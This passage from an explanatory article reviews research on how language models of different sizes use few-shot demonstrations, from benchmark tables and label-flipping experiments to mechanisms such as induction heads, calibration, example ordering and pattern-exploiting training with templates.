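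Even so, models with 4 billion parameters now score 27 to 30 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU. They have no such lead in choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene (HellaSwag), working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) or answering school science questions (ARC-Challenge). On HellaSwag, both still score lower than GPT-3. The gains are concentrated in academic knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the choice of training data. Some may also come from benchmark questions leaking into that data. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that this risk grows with the number of training tokens.

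Scores still differ by size among models of the same generation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the following scores for instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4, a family of open models, and one model from the previous generation, Gemma 3. The Gemma 4 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the scores are not few-shot. The tests are the mathematics contest AIME, a harder version of MMLU, difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) and tasks on a computer's command line.

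| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 2.3B | Gemma 4 4.5B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 67.6 | 60.0 | 69.4 | 77.2 | 85.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 43.4 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 77.5 | 89.2 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | 4.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |

Google DeepMind judges that the smallest Gemma 4 roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with a tenth of the parameters. Part of that progress comes from written reasoning, which Gemma 3 lacked, so pretraining doesn't account for all of it. The parameter count also makes the small model look slightly more efficient than it is, because 2.3 billion is an "effective" figure that leaves out more than half of its 5 billion parameters. Among these four Gemma 4 models, though, every increase in size raises every score. It is still close to true that a small model can't do the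 command-line tasks.

### Can small models use the examples?

A model's gain over zero-shot prompting is better evidence that it learned from the examples than a high few-shot score, which it might have reached without them. Touvron et al. and Hoffmann et al. both report this gain for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the models answer without any text to consult. The scores are the percentage of answers that match a reference answer exactly.

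| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Zero-shot | 64-shot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 10.1 | 28.2 | 18.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 14.6 | 29.9 | 15.3 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 16.6 | 35.5 | 18.9 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 23.8 | 39.9 | 16.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 33 billion | 1.4 trillion | 24.9 | 36.0 | 11.1 |
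| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 20.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 16.8 | 26.1 | 9.3 |

LLaMA-7B gains more than nine points from its examples, so a model doesn't need 100 billion parameters to benefit from them. Chinchilla gains slightly more than Gopher, which is four times its size. The difference is larger on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods, where ten demonstrations add 23 points to Chinchilla's score and 14 to Gopher's.

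Within the LLaMA family, the largest model gains the most on Natural Questions. The order reverses on TriviaQA, where 64 demonstrations add 7.6 points for LLaMA-7B and 4.8 for LLaMA-65B. These gains also don't measure learning alone, because only exact matches count and the demonstrations show how short the answer should be, which may help a model that already knew the fact.

### Do strong models still need examples?

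*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether worked solutions still help models solve mathematics problems. It used instruction-tuned models from several families, including Qwen2.5 from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 from 1 billion to 70 billion. The tests were GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

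On GSM8K, zero-shot prompting beat few-shot prompting once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring. Common evaluation software takes the last number in the output as the answer, which is often wrong when a zero-shot model puts its answer in a box and keeps writing. The demonstrations had seemed to help mainly because they taught the models an answer format that the software could read. A badly scored zero-shot baseline also made examples look more useful than they were for GPT-3 on WiC.

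Using the corrected scoring, Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations. Most results were no better than zero-shot prompting, and the occasional gains were around 0.2 points. Demonstrations with better solutions, written by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, helped slightly more but rarely beat zero-shot prompting. Replacing half of the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" did little harm in most settings. Cheng and colleagues infer that the models largely ignore the examples, probably because their training already included many step-by-step solutions.

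It may be too strong to say that models ignore demonstrations. On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 made 183 errors zero-shot and 182 with eight demonstrations, but it got only 91 problems wrong both times. Adding the demonstrations changed the outcome on about 14% of the problems, and the model got about as many newly right as newly wrong. Any change to the prompt might have done the same, so this isn't evidence that the model learned from the demonstrations, but they clearly affected what it wrote.

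In the study, demonstrations significantly raised accuracy for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and for two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and the original Qwen. The newer Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters did best zero-shot. How a model was trained therefore predicted its need for examples better than its size did.

Examples in the prompt can substantially lower the accuracy of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They gave the models DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions to problems similar to each question. On AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, one lowered it by 1–5% and three by 4–8%. Two of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's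 solutions, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the drop.

Wang and colleagues traced the errors to superficial copying. One question was about choosing chairs so that no chosen chair has both neighbours chosen too. The demonstration had a stricter rule against adjacent pairs, and the model applied that rule to the question. The solutions still contained useful information. Wang and colleagues had each model compare the demonstration problem with the question, extract a general strategy, and then solve the question without seeing the original solution. GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to 48% with this method, from 34% when it answered directly. That is a gain of about four questions out of 30, and the method needs several calls to the model for each answer.

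Demonstrations help more on tasks that are further from a model's training than mathematics, which current models have practised heavily. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) tests how well models estimate a patient's likelihood of developing dementia from their history. It measures the probability that a model ranks a patient who develops the disease above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. Five fixed examples written by GPT-5.4 raised the average from 0.552 to 0.648, which is still far from reliable. An instruction to reason step by step, without examples, achieved only 0.563. The examples also changed the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, which mentioned neurological signs or delirium in 80% of cases with examples and 13% without.

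Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, used a task that no model could have memorised, adapted from Lepori and colleagues. They placed names of fruit on a grid and gave the model a list of the fruits passed on a random walk of 48 to 80 steps. The model then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Each demonstration was a complete problem with the fruits placed differently, so copying an earlier answer wouldn't work.

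Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all improved on each of five grid layouts, and the gains levelled off as the number of demonstrations approached 32. In all, demonstrations helped nine models from seven families. Matsutani and colleagues analysed the activations of the Qwen3 models and found that demonstrations improved how the models used the layout of the grid, but not how well they encoded it. The researchers caution that part of the gain may come from shortcuts, such as ruling out fruits that can't be the answer.

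Matsutani and colleagues also found gains on web navigation, the board game Othello and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule. The ARC-AGI result is weaker evidence because the models solved few puzzles completely and the researchers instead counted correct cells. Copying the input grid gets 51% of the cells right on the first version of the test.

It is less clear which models gain most from demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues found that weak models benefited while strong ones did not, but *GRAD* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for demonstrations that another model writes to suit each question. Smaller models did better without demonstrations on datasets unlike those used to train the model that wrote them, while Qwen2.5-14B gained significantly on similar datasets. The two findings are compatible if weak models benefit from closely matched demonstrations and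 are easily misled by poorly matched ones. Neither finding supports a fixed number of parameters below which demonstrations stop working.

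## Why do larger frozen models get more out of examples?

The reason the larger models in a family usually do better with demonstrations depends on what the demonstrations do. They can support task recognition, by showing the model which familiar task to perform using what it learned in pretraining, or task learning, by giving it a new link between inputs and labels.

A model can use the demonstration "A warm and very funny film. Sentiment: positive" in two ways. It can recognise the task from the wording, having seen many film reviews in pretraining, or it can learn from the example which label goes with good reviews. A model that only recognises the task might answer later questions just as well if the example had the wrong label. If the label is "foo", nothing in pretraining connects it with good reviews, so the model has to learn the connection from the examples. Researchers separate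 the two abilities by changing the labels and keeping the reviews the same.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Label for "A warm and very funny film." | Ability that the test isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | neither, since both help |
| Random | positive or negative, by chance | recognition |
| Meaningless | foo | learning |
| Flipped | negative | learning strong enough to override the word's meaning |

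### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Demonstrations with correct labels usually gave a clear gain over zero-shot prompting, so most of that gain did not depend on the labels being right. When every label was wrong, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) lost nearly 10 points in classification but still beat its zero-shot score.

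Other changes lowered accuracy more. Using sentences from an unrelated source as the inputs lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as the labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the text, as usual. Listing only the inputs or only the labels, without pairing them, left the models about as accurate as with no demonstrations, or less accurate. In these tests, the demonstrations mainly showed what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

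Some effects were larger than these averages suggest. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Several of the models were hardly better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much. Min and colleagues tested GPT-3, the largest model, on only six of the 26 datasets, so their evidence about random labels comes mostly from models with at most 13 billion parameters.

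### Recognition and learning at different sizes

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, ran similar tests across model sizes. They used 16 classification datasets and three model families: GPT-3 from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, OPT from 350 million to 66 billion, and LLaMA from 7 billion to 65 billion. To test recognition, they gave the demonstrations random labels. To test learning, they used numbers as labels and removed all wording that might identify the task. They also reassigned the numbers to the classes for each prompt, because numbers can have associations from pretraining ("0" leans towards negative).

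Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as the number of demonstrations increased. With eight randomly labeled demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 was already about 10 points above guessing, and the smallest OPT about 5. Accuracy with correct labels rose with model size, so the gap between the two widened. The effect of size was clearest with number labels, where large models improved steeply with more demonstrations while small ones stayed about equally bad. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B were as accurate with numbers as with correct natural labels, but LLaMA-65B was not.

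On this evidence, learning depends strongly on model size, while recognition hardly does. That would help explain why a single demonstration gave GPT-3 much of its gain on SuperGLUE, where the answers are familiar words, while accuracy on the inserted-symbols puzzle kept rising with more demonstrations. The division is not perfectly clean. Pan and colleagues point out that a model might handle number labels by matching each number to a class it already knows, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Accuracy with number labels also rose less with size on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, than on classifying sentiment.

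### Flipped and meaningless labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in demonstrations to test whether demonstrations can override the meaning of a word. They gave models 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignores the flipping keeps its normal accuracy, and one that follows it perfectly scores 100% minus that figure. Accuracy well below 50% shows that the demonstrations have overridden the labels' usual meanings.

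As the researchers flipped more labels, small models' accuracy fell only slightly. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, dropped from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped, and PaLM models went as low as 31%. No size of GPT-3 scored below chance. Its 175-billion-parameter version stopped following the labels' usual meanings but did not adopt the reversed ones, so Jerry Wei and colleagues counted it as a "small" model.

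Replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar" lowered accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. On RTE, PaLM was near chance at 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. On hate speech detection, the jump came between 8 billion and 62 billion. On sentiment and several other tasks, even small models did better than chance.

The evidence for a size threshold is weaker than it looks. OpenAI had not published the sizes of text-davinci-002 and several other models in the study, so the researchers assumed their order by size. Only the PaLM models differed in size alone. Training also changed the result at a fixed size. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than PaLM with "foo" and "bar" as labels, by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters. But it never followed flipped labels enough for its accuracy to fall below guessing, probably because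 instruction tuning uses labels with their normal meanings and so reinforces those meanings.

Later studies disagree about how far smaller models can follow flipped labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually reproduced flipped labels significantly less accurately than normal ones. A model that followed only the demonstrations would have done equally well with both, so the meanings learned in pretraining still had an effect. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight demonstrations. The instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 92.5% on film reviews with eight correctly labelled demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, so it followed the flipped labels about half the time. One flipped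 demonstration lowered its scores on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points.

Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, but part of his argument rests on an "override rate" that is always zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. His accuracy figures show a model halfway between the original and flipped meanings of the labels, much like GPT-3. They also include a case of recognition, in which examples helped even though their labels were wrong. In judging whether two questions are duplicates, the same Llama model scored 40.6% zero-shot, 78.4% with correct labels and 71.6% with every label flipped.

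By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text. A model therefore does not need to be very large to override the meaning of a label, though large size helped in the model families of 2022 and 2023.

### Induction heads

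Most research on how language models use demonstrations concerns the attention heads in their layers. For each token, a head spreads a total weight of one over that token and the ones before it, and copies information mainly from the tokens with the most weight. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that one kind of head, the induction head, accounts for most of what models learn from context. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

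This takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it, so that B now carries a trace of A.
2. When A appears again, the induction head searches for a token with that trace, finds B and copies it into the prediction.

The rule works for any A and B, including tokens that never occurred together in pretraining. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models also have a looser version that matches similar items instead of identical ones. Given a new bad review, a head using this version would attend to earlier bad reviews and copy the label that followed them, which is few-shot classification.

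Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short period early on, and the model's ability to use earlier text improved sharply at the same time. When the researchers changed the network so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of this ability. For large models the evidence is only correlational, so induction heads could contribute without explaining most of the effect.

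*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured learning from context as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. After induction heads had formed, this difference was about the same in every model, from one with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters, which complicates the claim that larger models learn more from context. Larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained their whole advantage very early, most of it within the first ten tokens. After that, additional text helped small and large models about equally.

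Induction heads alone therefore do not predict that larger models get more out of examples. The finding is still compatible with the few-shot results, because loss on ordinary text differs from accuracy on a question. The same drop in loss in two models multiplies the probability of the correct token by the same factor in both. Suppose that demonstrations multiply the probability of the right label by 1.5 in two models choosing between two labels. In one model the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.45 and the answer is still wrong, while in the other it rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the answer becomes right. A larger model that starts with a higher probability on the right label can therefore gain more accuracy from the same drop in loss.

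### Inferring the task from the examples

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces in-context learning to the structure of pretraining text. A document usually keeps to one kind of content. A biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is processing, which the paper calls the document's concept. The model makes the same inference from the examples in a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the best guess is that the text pairs names with nationalities, so "Marie Curie was" should continue with "Polish".

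In probability terms, the model averages over all the concepts it might be dealing with:

*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(answer | concept, prompt) × *p*(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over the concepts, and the second factor changes with every demonstration. Suppose the right concept starts out 100 times less probable than a rival, but each demonstration is four times as probable under the right one. After four demonstrations the odds are 4⁴ to 100, or about 2.6 to 1, in favour of the right concept. After eight they are over 600 to 1, and the rival has almost no effect on the answer.

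Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model's answers approach the best possible as the number of examples grows. Prompts join examples in ways that natural text rarely does, such as following "German" with "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof therefore requires each example to provide more evidence about the concept than is lost in the transitions between examples, which is easier with longer examples. Both the inputs and the labels supply evidence, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that the wrong kind of input text does more harm than wrong labels.

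The theory mainly explains how a model recognizes a concept, because it assumes the right concept was already in the pretraining text. Xie and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on artificial documents built from five concepts. The networks learned from examples of those five concepts but failed on new ones. They also failed when the pretraining documents had only one concept, because they then never had to infer which concept applied.

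The theory also assumes that the model matches the pretraining text perfectly, so size can matter only by bringing a real model closer to that ideal, for instance by letting it represent rarer tasks. In the simulations, though, larger networks were sometimes more accurate from examples without predicting the training text any better. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, networks of 85 million and 115 million parameters had the same loss on held-out text, but their accuracies were 81.2% and 84.7%. With 100 tokens, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 88.7% at almost equal loss, and with 150 tokens it did not rise. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, so they are modest evidence for a separate effect of size. Architecture mattered more than size, since an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 95.8% with 50 and 100 tokens despite having only 28 million parameters.

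Other researchers dispute whether real models do anything like Bayesian inference. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study that found large language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Under this property, a learner's predictions should not drift, on average, as it takes in more examples drawn from those predictions. A model can violate this property and still behave roughly as the theory describes.

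### More features and more noise

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer an explanation in which size is central. They analyse a network so simple that they can calculate its best possible weights. It receives *M* examples, each a list of numbers **x**ᵢ with a numerical label *y*ᵢ, and predicts the label of a new input **x** as

*ŷ* = (1/*M*) Σ *y*ᵢ (**x**ᵢᵀ **U** **x**)

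The model weights each example's label in proportion to how well the example's input matches the new input. The matrix **U** determines which input features count in the match. Its rank *r*, the measure of model size here, is the number of independent features it can use. Shi and colleagues prove that the best small network keeps only the *r* features that vary most in pretraining, while a larger network keeps more features.

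Extra features help if the task depends on them. If it does not, they only add noise. When the smaller network already covers everything relevant, raising the rank from *r* to *r*′ increases the average squared error by about

(*r*′ − *r*)(*S* + σ²)/*M*

where *S* is the strength of the true signal and σ² is the amount of random error in the labels. With *S* = 1, σ² = 1 and 16 examples, each unnecessary feature adds 0.125 to the error. With perfect labels it adds half as much. Larger networks thus suffer more from wrong labels, and the difference shrinks as the number of examples grows. Shi and colleagues obtained a similar result for a second network in which size means the number of attention heads.

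They also tested Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on five tasks with 16 demonstrations. As they flipped more labels, the larger models lost much more accuracy than the smaller ones. When they added an irrelevant sentence to a review, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 attended mainly to the original sentence, while the 70-billion-parameter version attended to both.

The theory explains sensitivity to occasional wrong labels better than it explains how models respond when every label is flipped. It assumes random label errors, but a prompt with every label flipped consistently follows a different rule. In the formula above, reversing the sign of every *y*ᵢ reverses the prediction at any rank. The theory's networks have no prior knowledge of what the labels mean, so small and large ones would follow a complete flip equally. In the experiments on real models, such knowledge competes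 with the demonstrations.

### Which parts of the network do the work

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate groups of attention heads for task recognition and task learning. The recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations, and the learning heads attend more to the question. Induction heads overlap with the recognition heads, which helps explain why disabling induction heads lowers accuracy so much. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024), Wang, Tang and colleagues found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with more competition do worse with demonstrations. They combined two small models and beat a single model with more than twice the parameters, so part of the advantage of larger models is that one network can accommodate both abilities better.

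Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the whole process for prompts that sort short sentences into two classes with labels such as "foo" and "bar". They studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, the process goes as follows:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers look back from each label to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the label's activations. The activations at the word "bar", for example, now also represent "complaint".
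2. Two heads near the end of the prompt work out the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare this class with the classes stored at the labels and copy the labels that match. They are induction heads of the looser kind, which match on meaning.
4. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the probability of the label that came last, which the readers would otherwise favour.

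The third step also depends on whether any label has appeared twice. If none has, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, and the model tends not to give a label at all. The model gave the right label only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. A model that copied a label after every arrow in ordinary text would usually be wrong, so it makes sense that pretraining would produce this dependence.

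Gao and Gao tested each step by changing activations and measuring the effect on the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 means the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one. Disabling 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74, while disabling 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. No single head directly contributed more than 0.2 to the margin, so a large margin needs many heads.

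They then compared four sizes of Qwen3 on easy distinctions, such as animals versus food, with twelve demonstrations. They ran each prompt once with its natural labels and once with the labels flipped, so they could separate the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations from the part that follows the meaning of the label words.

| | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
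| Part that follows the demonstrations | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Margin with "foo" and "bar" type labels | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |

With flipped labels the two parts work against each other, so the margin is the first row minus the second. Both grow with size, but the pull of the demonstrations grows faster. The two cancel out in the smallest model, while the largest favours the flipped label by a factor of nearly three. This matches the pattern Jerry Wei and colleagues found, but at far smaller sizes and without a sudden change in the mechanism. All four models have the same kinds of heads. From the smallest model to the largest, the combined effect of the readers nearly triples, and that of the brakes that hold back word meaning grows by a factor of about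 2.3.

Of the explanations considered here, this one predicts a size effect most directly. A larger model has more heads that can add to the margin, and it needs them because each adds little. However, the evidence covers only four models from one family. The tasks are also easy, which may be why Qwen3-8B follows flipped labels more than Krishna Kumar's Llama model of the same size. His model had also received instruction tuning. In Qwen3-4B, that kind of further training multiplied both parts of the margin by about 2.5 and left the balance between them nearly unchanged.

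The mechanism does not require a large model. Gao and Gao trained a network of just 3.4 million parameters from scratch on artificial prompts of this kind, and it answered with a margin of about 10 using one or two reader heads. Among the general models, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 never developed reader heads, though the smaller Qwen3-0.6B did. Pretraining on ordinary text seems to produce these heads more readily in larger models, but parameter count alone does not determine whether they form.

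### Label bias

A small model's accuracy can also understate how well it distinguishes between inputs. According to Krishna Kumar, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that prompted models are biased towards the label that occurs most often in the demonstrations, the label that occurs last, and words that are common in general text. Any of these biases can push every answer towards one label. A model that always answers "positive" scores 50% on a balanced test, even if it consistently gives "positive" a lower probability for bad reviews than for good ones.

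Calibration corrects for this by measuring the bias and dividing it out. The user runs the same prompt with a question that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. Any preference that the model shows there must come from the prompt and not from the question. For each real question, the corrected score of label *y* is

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y* | prompt, question) / *p*(*y* | prompt, "N/A")

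Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 when the input is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the input is the review "No reason to watch it." Without correction, the model labels the review positive. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.86 for "positive" and 1.33 for "negative", which changes the label to negative, the right answer. The method needs no labelled examples beyond those in the prompt.

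Calibration shifts the answers to all questions in the same direction, so it can reveal a distinction that the model already makes but cannot create one. Some of the smaller GPT-3 models' near-chance scores on tasks such as RTE could come from a bias toward one answer, though we can't tell how many from accuracy alone.

### The order of the examples

The order of the demonstrations can also change the answer. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu and colleagues (2021) found that order alone could make the difference between accuracy near chance and accuracy near the best of the time, even for the largest models then available. They chose better orders by having the model generate its own test inputs and discarding the orders that led it to give nearly all of them the same label.

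Xie and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their small simulated networks. When they tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, accuracy within a set varied by 10 to 40 points. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found that rearranging the demonstrations left the average margin unchanged but shifted the margin on half of the prompts by more than 1. Averaging over many random orders hides this sensitivity. That may be why the choice of demonstrations seemed to matter so little for GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, where Brown and colleagues usually drew a new set for each question. Someone who uses one prompt for every question gets the full effect of whichever order they chose.

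The same shift probably does more harm in a small model. A shift of 1 rarely reverses an answer when the typical margin is 2.4, as in Qwen3-8B with invented labels, but it easily can when the margin is 0.3, as in Qwen3-0.6B. If the shifts are about as large at every model size, a small model will seem worse at learning from examples than it is, and its measured accuracy will depend more on the choice of prompt.

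## How can a template let a small model learn from 32 examples?

If a small frozen model gains little from demonstrations, an alternative is to train it on them. Gao and colleagues tried both with RoBERTa-large on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would score about 33%. The frozen model scored 47.1% with 32 demonstrations in its prompt, and standard fine-tuning on 16 examples per class scored only 48.4%. Fine-tuning through a template on the same examples scored 77.2%.

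The problem with standard fine-tuning starts with the 2,048 random weights in the new classification head. The head receives each film review as 1,024 numbers, so it can nearly always split 32 reviews into any two groups, even groups drawn at random. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore weak evidence that the head has learned to tell praise from complaint, since it may be separating the reviews by length.

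Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, illustrate the problem with restaurant reviews. Suppose "This was the best pizza I've ever had." has label A and "You can get better sushi for half the price." has label B. The label for "Pizza was average. Not worth the price." is B if the labels record whether the text mentions prices, and A if they record the kind of food. The two examples don't show which task is intended, but a person who knew the task would need no examples.

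### Scoring words instead of classes

A template avoids the random head by reusing the output layer from pretraining, which has a list of weights **w** for every word in the vocabulary. The network computes a list of numbers **h** at the gap in "It was ___.", and multiplying the two lists gives a word's score. The probability of class *y* is

*p*(*y* | review) = exp(**w**ᵧ · **h**) / Σ exp(**w**ᵧ′ · **h**)

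where **w**ᵧ holds the weights of the label word for *y*, and the sum runs over the label words only. Other words that would fit the gap, such as "boring", do not count.

This is the same softmax that a classification head uses, and the weights for the label words "great" and "terrible" also contain 2,048 numbers in total. But pretraining has already set these weights, using an enormous amount of text in which people called things great or terrible. Copying the two words' weights into a classification head would have the same effect. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) did this with instruction-tuned models, starting the new head from the vocabulary weights of answer words such as "Yes" and "No".

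If the model gives "great" a score of 2.0 and "terrible" a score of 1.0 for the review "No reason to watch it.", the softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the model gets the review wrong. The loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is the word's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the right word and 0 for the wrong one. That gives +0.73 for "great" and −0.73 for "terrible".

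A training step therefore lowers the score of "great" and raises the score of "terrible" by the same amount. If one step moved both scores by the full 0.73, "great" would fall to 1.27 and "terrible" would rise to 1.73. The probability of "terrible" would rise to 0.61 and the loss would fall to 0.49. In practice the step changes the weights that produce the scores, so it also changes the scores the two words get for other reviews. This is how the model can learn something general from a single review.

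With the template, the model classifies most reviews correctly from the start, unlike this one. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, Gao and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large with the template got 83.6% right before any training, while standard fine-tuning got 81.4% after training on 32 examples.

The method works only if each label word is a single token, which rules out many tasks. Schick and Schütze later extended it to longer answers. If the vocabulary splits "terrible" into "terri" and "ble", their program puts two gaps in the template. It first fills the gap whose correct piece is more probable, then computes the probability of the other piece given the first. The score for "terrible" is the product of the two probabilities. This would take too much computation during training, so there the program predicts both pieces at once.

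### Pattern-exploiting training

The method that let ALBERT match GPT-3 on SuperGLUE is pattern-exploiting training, or PET. Schick and Schütze designed it for someone who has a few labelled examples, plenty of unlabelled text and no way of telling which template will work best. It has four steps:

1. The user writes several templates. For restaurant reviews with one to five stars, Schick and Schütze wrote four, including "Just ___!" before the review and "All in all, it was ___." after it. All four share the label words "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great".
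2. The program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each template, and repeats this three times with different random seeds. To keep the copies from forgetting their general command of language, it mixes in a little ordinary gap-filling on unlabelled text. The loss is (1 − α) times the classification loss plus α times the gap-filling loss, with α set to 0.0001 because the gap-filling loss is much larger.
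3. The fine-tuned copies label the unlabelled texts together. The program averages their scores, giving more weight to templates that did well on the training examples before any training, and converts the averages into probabilities, or soft labels. It halves the scores first, which makes the labels less extreme. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 become 0.62 and 0.38 instead of 0.73 and 0.27.
4. The program trains one final classifier on the soft labels.

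The final classifier has a standard head with random starting weights. This does little harm, because the head now learns from thousands of examples instead of a few dozen.

Some templates are much worse than others and produce wrong labels, so Schick and Schütze also devised an iterative version, iPET. It gives each copy of the model a new training set labelled by a random quarter of the other copies, favouring texts they label confidently. It then retrains every copy on its new set and repeats the process. The sets grow fivefold each round, from 10 labelled examples to 50, 250 and 1,250. Accuracy was clearly lower when Schick and Schütze enlarged the set in one jump, probably because the early models mislabelled too much.

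The following table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large in per cent. The tasks are predicting star ratings (Yelp), sorting news into four topics (AG's News), sorting questions into ten topics (Yahoo), and MNLI, which has the same three classes as SNLI. The number of labelled examples is the total for each task.

| Labelled examples | Method | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
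| 10 | Standard fine-tuning | 21.1 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 34.2 |
| 10 | PET | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| 10 | iPET | 57.6 | 89.3 | 70.7 | 43.2 |
| 100 | Standard fine-tuning | 53.0 | 86.0 | 62.9 | 47.9 |
| 100 | PET | 61.9 | 88.3 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| 100 | iPET | 62.9 | 89.6 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| 1,000 | Standard fine-tuning | 63.0 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
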